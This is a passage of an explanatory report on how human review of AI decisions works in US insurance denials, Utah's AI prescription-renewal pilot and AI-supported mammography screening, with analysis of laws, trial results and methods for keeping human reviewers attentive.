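Under Elkins (2026), *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the plaintiffs must ask to represent a wider class by December 31, 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. The two sides are also arguing over damages. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs say one measure is how much members overpaid for insurance that lacked the promised review. On that theory, a member could lose money even if the denial was medically correct, much as an unread radiology report can support a false claim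 even if the draft was accurate.

Both lawsuits depend partly on what the insurers promised their members. An insurer that lost could drop the promise from next year's contract, so a win for the patients would not guarantee real review unless legislation also required it.

### What a high reversal rate shows

If patients win 90% of appeals, the share of all denials that are wrong may be lower, because patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. A doctor may also send new information with the appeal, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

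The share of denials that patients appeal therefore matters as much as the reversal rate. In Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, patients appealed about one in five prior authorisation denials and won about 80% of those appeals, according to House committee figures reported by ProPublica. Out of 1,000 denials, that means about 200 appeals and 160 reversals, and nobody re-examined the other 800. Assuming the appeals were decided correctly, 16% of the original denials were wrong if all 800 were correct, and 96% were wrong if none were.

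Cigna expected patients to appeal only 5% of PxDx denials. At the same success rate, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. Ali Rogin of PBS cited federal data for 2021 in which patients appealed only about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials. With so few appeals, even a reversal rate of 100% would be almost no evidence about the denials that weren't appealed.

A high reversal rate shows that the first review often fails in the cases someone looks at again. To measure the overall failure rate, an independent doctor would have to re-read a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. Laboratories already do this with negative Pap smears.

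Because few patients appeal, errors also cost the insurer little. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 100 claims of $300 each, five patients appeal and four win. The insurer pays $1,200 and keeps $28,800. Even if each appeal costs $300 to process, the insurer is still $27,300 better off than if it had paid all 100 claims.

### California's SB 1120 and later state laws

California's legislature responded with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. The law applies to AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its system is not AI. Other states followed with different approaches.

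| Law | What counts as review | Who can inspect | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 (2025) | A competent licensed professional considers the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | State health plan and insurance regulators can inspect the software | Regulators can fine health plans; a wilful violation by a plan is a crime |
| Texas, SB 815 (2025) | An automated system may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | The insurance commissioner can audit use of the system at any time | Up to $25,000 per violation under general insurance law |
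| Maryland, HB 820 (2025) | Software may not deny care or replace the health professional's role | The insurance commissioner can inspect the software, and insurers must report whether they used it in denials | Existing insurance penalties |
| Arizona, HB 2175 (2026) | A medical director reviews each denial individually, uses independent judgment and does not rely solely on another source's recommendation | The state insurance department, under its general powers | Existing insurance penalties |

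California's definition is the most useful for judging a sign-off because it lists what the professional must consider. A doctor who approved 50 denials in ten seconds could not have considered 50 patients' histories. Arizona requires individual review, which also rules out approval in batches, but its rule is less specific about what the doctor must read. Texas's wording is the strictest about software, but it is unclear when a system that selects claims for a doctor to deny has "partly" made the decision.

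A regulator that inspects only an insurer's software could find that it follows every rule and still miss that the insurer's doctors approve whatever it sends them. To detect that, the regulator would also need to know when the doctors opened the records and signed, and what share of proposed denials they rejected. Patients can often request their own claim files, but a single file can't show that the same doctor signed thousands of other denials that week.

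The state laws also leave out many patients. About two-thirds of American workers with employer coverage are in plans where the employer pays the claims itself, and ERISA generally exempts those plans from state insurance law. Federal law also overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. It requires a physician or another suitable professional to review their medical denials, and in 2024 CMS told the plans that they may not end a patient's care based on an algorithm's prediction alone. Patients must mostly rely on CMS to enforce these rules.

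### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare has seldom required approval before treatment. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI and other software to review certain outpatient services, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. A doctor or hospital can request approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before payment. The software can help a company approve a request, but a licensed clinician must confirm any refusal.

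CMS had good reason to look for waste. By its figures, annual Medicare spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to over $10 billion in 2024. But it chose to pay the companies a share of the spending that their reviews avert, adjusted for their performance on measures of the review process, the experience of doctors and patients, and clinical outcomes. In simplified form:

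payment = share × averted spending × quality adjustment

Suppose a company's share is 10% (an invented figure) and it refuses 1,000 procedures that would have cost $10,000 each. Before any adjustment, it earns $1 million. If its clinicians also confirm 100 wrong refusals that nobody overturns, it earns another $100,000. The quality adjustment would have to cut the company's total payment by more than 9% to make those extra refusals unprofitable. A measure of response time would not detect them, nor would a measure based on appeals if nobody appealed.

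WISeR has some protections that PxDx lacked. Doctors and hospitals can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and with thousands of dollars at stake they have more reason to persist than a patient with a $350 bill. If they succeed, the procedure goes ahead and there is no saving for the company to share. The companies must also apply Medicare's existing coverage rules and cannot write stricter ones. These protections work less well for a patient whose doctor gives up or recommends something else, because the patient may never learn whether the reviewing clinician read the record.

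It is too early to say whether WISeR has reduced waste without blocking useful care. The first year's claims are not complete, and a fall in spending would be hard to interpret because CMS also sharply cut what it pays for skin substitutes in 2026. Spending on them would probably have fallen even without the new reviews. Outsiders could judge the clinicians' part only if CMS published how often clinicians rejected the software's proposed refusals and how often those rejections were right.

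## Software that renews prescriptions in Utah

In Utah, software from a company called Doctronic renews prescriptions for people whose supply is running out. It proposes approvals, unlike insurers' software, which proposes refusals for doctors to sign. The programme started in January 2026 with a doctor checking every renewal, and the state plans to reduce the checking as results accumulate.

### How Utah suspended its own rules

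Federal law lets pharmacies dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner licensed to prescribe them, and each state decides who qualifies. Renewals also need a licensed prescriber's order because a drug that suited a patient last year may not suit them now, for example if their kidneys have weakened or another doctor has added a drug that interacts with it. Software has no licence, so a company that let it renew prescriptions would normally be breaking the law.

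Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can suspend a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, and extend the suspension twice, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, the state made exceptions to its laws on licensure, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*. Utah can't waive federal law, which technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either. But the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

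The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The software may renew a prescription from a licensed professional for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. The original list of eligible drugs had 192 entries, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression.

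The list excludes controlled substances. It also excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The monitoring exclusion is looser than it sounds, because the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose doctors normally check with blood tests.

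### One renewal under each kind of checking

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the details with records from Surescripts, a network that tracks prescriptions. It then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It must refer the case to a doctor if the records conflict, the case is too complex or the answers suggest a complication. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any time. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a reporter tried to renew a normally eligible drug, but the software refused and transferred the reporter to a video chat.

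Suppose a woman who takes amlodipine for high blood pressure mentions that she gets dizzy when she stands up. The software wrongly treats this as unimportant and recommends renewing the prescription for another 90 days, whereas a careful doctor would want a blood pressure reading first. The next step depends on which of the agreement's three phases the programme is in.

| Phase | What doctors check | The woman's renewal |
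|---|---|---|
| One: first 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | The doctor can hold it until she has taken a reading |
| Two: next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards | She may already be taking the tablets when the doctor notices the mistake |
| Three: everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards | There is at least a 90% chance that no doctor reads it |

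In phase three, the pharmacist may be the only professional who looks at the renewal before the patient takes the tablets. The steps in the agreement don't include telling the patient's usual doctor.

The state has since changed how it counts the first 250. Under the original agreement, doctors were to check renewals for the first 250 patients, whatever drug they took. Only five of the 192 drugs belong to the class that prevents blood clots, so if patients had requested every drug equally often, doctors would have checked six or seven renewals in that class. Now each group of drugs moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions within the group and with the office's approval. If the groups are the nine classes on the original list, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals before every group reaches phase two.

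For phase two, the agreement requires doctors to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes doctors checking only 10% of cases.

### How many errors 250 checks could miss

Suppose that 1% of the renewals the software recommends are unsafe. A batch of 250 would contain 2.5 unsafe renewals on average, but it might contain none:

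chance of no unsafe renewals = (1 − 0.01)^250 ≈ 8%

If doctors recognise only 70% of unsafe renewals, the chance that they find none rises to about 17%. Even if doctors recognised every unsafe renewal, finding none in 250 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

Rarer errors are much easier to miss. If one renewal in 1,000 is unsafe, there is a 78% chance that a batch of 250 contains no unsafe renewals, and a 29% chance that the 1,250 in the original first two phases contain none. One of Doctronic's founders said that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year, according to Fortune (2026). If one in 1,000 were unsafe, 30,000 renewals would include about 30 unsafe ones. A 10% sample would contain about three of them, and no doctor would check the other 27.

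The initial sample can therefore reveal a system that is often wrong, but not one that makes a serious mistake once in a thousand cases. Counting by group helps most when a fault affects only one kind of drug. If 1% of renewals of clot-preventing drugs were unsafe, 250 checks within that group would probably reveal the problem, but six or seven almost certainly wouldn't.

### Results from the first five months

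The state published its first results in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

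An overrule rate of 9% suggests the doctors weren't simply signing everything, but it doesn't show how many unsafe renewals they missed. They judged each case from the information the software had gathered, so they couldn't easily notice a question it had failed to ask.

When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of recommended renewals. For every 1,000 requests, that means 720 recommended renewals, and the first doctor wanted more information on about 65 of them. The second doctor would have approved about 43 of those, leaving 22 that neither approved.

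The 97% figure is biased in the software's favour because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the software, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer test would also send a random sample of approved renewals to a second doctor who didn't know what the software or the first doctor had decided. Utah requires at least 95% agreement in its newer programmes for diagnosing and treating patients. Doctronic would fail that standard at 91% and pass at 97%.

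The state told its medical board that doctors agreed with the software as often as with each other (State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*). Agreement between doctors is a reasonable benchmark for doubtful cases, but doctors who often disagree are a poor guide to which renewals are safe. The reviewing doctors also worked with Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation.

About three months into the programme, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from the disagreements as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have good evidence of benefits. About seven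 months in, every renewal still needed a doctor's approval.

### Is shrinking review better evidence than a permanent signature?

Phase one produces better evidence of safety than an ordinary signature does, because doctors record each disagreement and the state sees the results. Ordinary renewals usually leave no record of how often a closer look would have changed the doctor's decision. In its May memo, the Utah office said that covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue with "limited individualized review", though it acknowledged that precise national figures are scarce. If doctors often sign without checking carefully, replacing their signatures removes less protection than it seems to.

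Unlike checking a sample, requiring a signature on every case still gives the doctor a chance to stop an unsafe renewal before the patient takes the drug, provided the doctor reads the case. Like the rescreening of Pap smears, the phase-three sample corrects few errors and is useful mainly for deciding whether the software should continue to act alone.

The value of the full review also depends on what happens after the software changes. The agreement provides for continual improvement of the system, but no clause restarts the count of 250 after an update. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more after seeing which referrals doctors thought unnecessary. Such a change could make the earlier results a poor guide because it affects borderline cases, where a wrong approval is most likely. Restarting full review for the affected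 drugs would fix this at modest cost.

The company has a financial reason to want less checking. It initially charged $4 per renewal, which it said covered identity checks and medical records, according to Medical Economics (2026). If a doctor's time costs $3.26 a minute, as in the first section's example, two minutes of review cost more than the fee. Referrals also cost the company money, because patients whom the software turns down can get a free video visit that normally costs $39. These prices suggest that the company gains by referring fewer cases, although the office maintains that its agreements remove any such incentive. As the checking shrinks, it therefore becomes more important that someone independent chooses the sample and an outside reviewer checks it.

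### Objections and changes

In April 2026, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects and interactions at each renewal. The state refused the next day, mainly because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That answered the concern about phase one but did not address the concern about later phases.

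The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, objects to any renewal that a doctor doesn't review at the time. The American Medical Association warned that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In a commentary that TechTarget describes, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, raised the concern that once officials have accepted a system, its maker may be able to change it substantially with much less scrutiny.

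Supporters answer that patients are also harmed when they can't get a renewal. The Utah office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to trouble getting the prescription, including its cost. Renewal software could help with only part of that, and Utah hasn't yet shown that patients using it take their medicines more reliably.

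The criticism changed the programme. The state removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. The May memo proposed that Doctronic ask about bleeding before renewing certain blood thinners, and require laboratory results on file and a doctor's visit after about 90 days. It recommended encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their full medical records, because many Utahns have no regular doctor. The medical board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office.

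Utah has approved more programmes. Legion Health may renew some psychiatric drugs, August AI will handle routine renewals, and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health's software goes further and issues first prescriptions for acne creams, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Doctors approve the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, review the next 500 patients' prescriptions daily after they are issued, and then check a weekly sample. If 1% of prescriptions were unsafe, the first 100 would have a 37% chance of containing none. The creams' low risk partly justifies the smaller number.

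Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026. The office can extend it, but it is unclear whether it has done so.

### The doctor's name and the company's insurance

A licensed doctor's name appears on every renewal. In phase one, that doctor or a colleague has approved the case. Later, the name may mean only that doctors approved the rules the software follows. The prescription will look the same either way, much as a radiology report looks the same whether or not the doctor read it before signing.

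Under the agreement, Utah's licensing division will not discipline a doctor solely for being the named prescriber, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. This is fair, since the state allows these renewals to go unread by a doctor. But it also removes the risk to their licence that doctors normally take when prescriptions are issued in their name. The office's public guidance describes the licensing standards for responsible professionals as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with this exemption. The exemption probably wouldn't protect a phase-one reviewer who approved renewals unread, because that doctor is responsible for reviewing them as well as being the named prescriber.

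Patients can still sue. IT Brief UK reports that Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI system, and Oskowitz said of possible harm to patients, "we will take the risk". But in May the Utah office found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

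The October 2025 agreement did not require malpractice insurance. The office now says that companies in its programmes must have insurance covering AI or set aside their own money for claims, and may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Insurance gives patients a better chance of being paid, but the state still needs the doctors' checks to identify unsafe renewals.

### What medical boards expect elsewhere

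Outside such programmes, the doctor is usually responsible for the decision. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American doctors, says that a doctor who uses AI remains responsible for the result and should be able to explain why they followed or rejected its advice. The federation considers failing to apply human judgment to AI output a breach of professional duty. Its member boards do not have to follow this guidance.

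No American medical board appears to have publicly disciplined a doctor for approving AI output unread. Boards have punished doctors for a close equivalent, approving online drug orders from a questionnaire without properly assessing the patient, so they probably don't need new powers. But they lack a way to notice unread approvals, because they rely heavily on complaints and a patient who receives the right drug has no reason to complain. Utah collects agreement rates every month, so it has better information about Doctronic's reviewers than a board normally has about doctors in ordinary clinics.

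### Laws on AI acting as a licensed professional

While Utah has let software renew prescriptions, several other states have restricted AI in health care. In 2025, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own, and required a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Nevada also restricted AI in mental health care that year. Oregon reserved nursing titles for humans, and California banned AI products from using terms that imply a health care licence. The Oregon and California laws protect patients from being misled about who is advising them, but they don't determine how carefully a human must check the advice.

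Since September 2025, Texas has taken a middle course, letting practitioners use AI in diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients about its use. Review is therefore a legal duty, though a regulator would still need evidence of what the practitioner read.

Representative David Schweikert introduced the federal Healthy Technology Act in January 2025. It would let AI count as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA approves, clears or authorises the product. This would settle part of the conflict between Utah's programme and federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla programme raises questions about whether its software is a medical device that needs FDA review and whether federal law limits prescribing to licensed humans. Congress has not passed the bill. It doesn't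 require a doctor to check any prescriptions, so states and the FDA would have to decide how many cases doctors review and when they may review fewer.

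## Arrangements meant to keep the human look independent

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads a screening mammogram. European guidelines recommend two, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, though a shortage of breast radiologists makes this hard to sustain. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that several Swedish and Danish screening programmes have introduced AI, largely because of staff shortages. Their experience helps show what happens when software does part of the independent second reading.

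### Double reading in Germany and Sweden

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure that Germany's screening programme follows under a binding national guideline. Two radiologists read each woman's four images independently. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist, and the programme recalls the woman only if the suspicion remains. A reader who skims the images therefore can't clear a woman whose images the other reader finds suspicious. In Sweden, too, two radiologists normally read each examination, and they can refer difficult cases to a joint meeting.

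German statutory health insurers and Swedish regional governments fund these programmes, and the second reading is part of the standard service even when the second reader agrees with the first. Medicare, by contrast, usually refuses to pay for a second reading of an emergency X-ray that only confirms the first.

When AI replaces a second reading, a contractor paid a fixed sum per woman keeps the saving. If the region pays for each reading instead, the region keeps it. A contractor paid a fixed sum therefore has more reason to drop readings than one paid per reading.

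Paying for two readings doesn't guarantee that both are careful, because each reader may relax knowing that a colleague will look too. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. But the crews decided together, whereas mammogram readers first judge separately.

### MASAI: one reader for most women

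The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial replaced most second readings in its AI group with software. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to two groups (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In one group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other, a program called Transpara first scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10.

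The radiologists saw the score from the start, but the software hid its marks on suspicious areas until they chose to display them. They were instructed to do so only at the end of the reading, and to recall every woman in the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The researchers showed the scores early to create what they called a "beneficial bias". A low score was meant to make a radiologist less likely to recall a healthy woman, and a high one less likely to miss a cancer. The radiologist therefore judged the images knowing the software's score, although the software had produced it without the radiologist's opinion.

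*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| Measure | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
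| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it doesn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers.

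The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer afterwards, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save some lives, but some of these cancers might never have become dangerous.

The trial is strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read for, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the result. But because the researchers introduced the scores, the hidden marks and the recall instruction together, the trial can't show whether hiding the marks helped.

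The radiologists didn't accept every warning. Despite the instruction, they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in the riskiest group. But this is little evidence of how carefully they searched the low-scoring examinations, where only one radiologist could catch a cancer that the software had missed.

### PRAIM: radiologists who chose when to use AI

The German study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read each examination, with help from Vara's software. The software tagged the 57% of examinations it rated least suspicious as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, it provided a "safety net". The radiologist first read the images without any warning. If they judged the examination unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area, and they had to accept or reject the alert.

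The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their verdict in 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues believe screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other reader might have caught some. After statistical adjustment, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate hardly changed.

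PRAIM was not randomised. The 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to open it in the AI viewer, and an examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used that viewer. The "normal" tag was already visible when they chose. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once. The group without AI therefore contained more suspicious examinations.

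The researchers weighted the data to correct for this, and several alternative analyses gave similar results. That makes the finding more credible, though weighting cannot rule out every unmeasured reason for a radiologist's choice. The switching also shows how convenience can defeat a safeguard, because radiologists who switched gave up its protection for the examinations most likely to need it.

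In the AI viewer, the median reading time was 16 seconds (four seconds per image) for examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. Some of the difference is reasonable because the tagged examinations were probably easier. But the researchers couldn't time readings in the ordinary software, so it is unclear how long radiologists would have spent on the same images without the tag. MASAI recorded the number of readings but not how long they took. Neither study's results show where radiologists looked or how thoroughly they searched before seeing the software's marks.

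Other programmes have kept the readers fully independent. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's results, and a high AI score sent it to a consensus discussion even if both had cleared it, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Eisemann and colleagues report that in ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with 4% fewer recalls. The increase in cancers found was much larger in MASAI, although its radiologists saw the AI's scores. The software and study designs differed, so this doesn't prove that sharing the score was better, but factors other than independence evidently matter too.

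### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

PRAIM's safety net used one of four methods that might keep reviewers attentive. Researchers have tested two of the methods on clinicians using AI, having them record a judgment first and paying them for accuracy. The other two, having reviewers justify their decisions and inserting known errors, come mainly from aviation.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the first arrangement on 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs. The rows on right and wrong advice cover only the findings on which radiologists were least likely to disagree.

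| Measure | AI shown at once | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

Judging first seems to have kept radiologists from following some wrong advice, but also some right advice. With so few participants, the four-point gain on wrong advice could easily be chance. The experiment found no added time, but individual speeds varied so much that it could have missed a modest slowdown.

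Participants who judged first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, and about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. Recording a judgment first may therefore reduce over-reliance partly by making doctors less willing to reconsider, which would worsen the under-reliance that Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists.

In PRAIM, by contrast, radiologists changed 48% of the verdicts that the safety net challenged. Its alert was rare, pointed to a particular spot and required an answer, whereas the veterinary radiologists faced 33 predictions per image and could ignore them all. A few specific alerts may be better at making people reconsider than a long list of predictions.

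People also tend to dislike having to decide first. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which this requirement reduced over-reliance, but participants preferred and trusted designs without it. A hospital that buys the software its doctors like best may therefore avoid the safer design. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested an alternative in which people answered parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer to the whole. People using this design didn't show the over-reliance that appeared when people saw the AI's top two answers.

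A radiologist who must record a verdict before seeing the AI's can get around the requirement by entering "normal" immediately and waiting for an alert. A hospital could detect this by comparing first verdicts with final ones. If one radiologist's first verdicts miss far more cancers than their colleagues' do, that radiologist may not be examining the scans properly before the alert.

The FDA told radiologists to read mammograms before displaying the marks from computer-aided detection (CAD) software, but relied on them to comply. It could instead clear detection software only if the program withholds its output until the radiologist has recorded an assessment. Malpractice insurers could offer lower premiums for using software with this feature, since mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's flag. Withholding output doesn't suit triage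 software, because moving a scan to the top of the list reveals the AI's result before anyone reads the scan.

### Having to justify the decision

*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes how strongly an automated aid can affect attention. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with an aid that announced events needing a response. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice in an average of 3.92 of six cases, although they knew their gauges were always right. The aided students still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

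In a flight simulation study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that accountability reduced errors from over-reliance on automation when participants had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A doctor whose employer asks only about slow days is accountable for speed instead.

In another experiment, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an automated aid. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but accountability eliminated the difference, according to *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*.

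The results for professionals are less encouraging. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed airline-type accountability on pilots in a simulator, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Doctors resemble the pilots more than the students because they already answer to courts and licensing boards, so an extra demand for accountability may add little.

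Reminding people that they are responsible may add even less. Kupfer and colleagues gave people an AI system for choosing job applicants and told some that they were responsible for the decision. This didn't make them check the applicants' details more, but a warning that the system could make errors did. A sentence above the signature line saying that the doctor accepts responsibility is much like the reminder that didn't increase checking.

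Accountability can also make judgments worse. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Those who expected to justify their ratings or earn a reward for accuracy gave harsher and less accurate ratings if they had also heard that a supervisor rated the interviewer badly. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites a review which found that accountability usually works best when people learn of it before deciding and don't know what their audience thinks. An insurer's medical director who must explain decisions to a manager responsible for costs knows what the manager would prefer.

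A better arrangement would have an outside doctor question reviewers about a random sample of cases, including some where they agreed with the software. If each discussion took two minutes and covered one case in 50, it would add an average of 2.4 seconds per case, or about 13 cents at the first section's example rate of $3.26 a minute. The indirect cost could be larger, because participants in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* took longer when they expected to justify how they had worked with an AI agent. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last.

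Written justifications are easy to fake, because generative AI can produce a plausible one for any decision. Spoken questions about the image are harder to prepare for. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, already requires regular evaluations of hospital doctors' performance and could add such questions to them. State insurance regulators could require similar questioning of doctors who sign denials.

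### Inserting known errors

Airport security officers rarely see a real bomb, so their X-ray machines sometimes add a fake weapon to the scan of a real bag. An officer who flags the bag learns at once that it was a test, and one who lets it pass is told about the miss. The same method could measure how well doctors catch AI errors, which are also rare.

Two laboratory results support part of the idea, though neither comes from clinicians using AI. In 2007 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback help people stay alert to rare ones afterwards. Kupfer and colleagues describe process-control experiments in which people who had seen an automated system fail during training relied on it less later.

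*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes such exercises for organisations that use AI, with healthcare staff as its example. The paper doesn't test them, so the size of any benefit in medicine is unknown. Britain's breast screening readers already take regular tests on mammograms with known answers, but they know when they are being tested.

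A radiologist who reads 14,000 scans a year with software that errs on 0.1% of them encounters only about 14 errors. Reviewing 50 errors inserted as a test, at three minutes each, would take two and a half hours a year, worth about $490 at the fee in the first section. If the radiologist caught 35 of them, their true catch rate would probably be between 56% and 81%. This estimate is precise enough to identify someone who signs everything, but not to rank competent colleagues.

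A hospital must not attach a false AI result to a current patient's scan, because the radiologist might believe it. It would have to test radiologists with old scans that have known answers, put invented names on them, and keep the signed reports out of anyone's medical record. Radiologists might learn to recognise the test cases by their missing history or unusual record numbers, and then search only those carefully. A hospital that wanted good scores could also choose errors that are easy to spot.

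Inserted errors can also distort trust in the software. In the example, they would raise the share of wrong outputs the radiologist sees from 0.1% to nearly 0.5%, which might lead the radiologist to reject too many correct ones. It would help to tell radiologists the software's real error rate and to insert correct outputs to measure how often radiologists wrongly overrule them.

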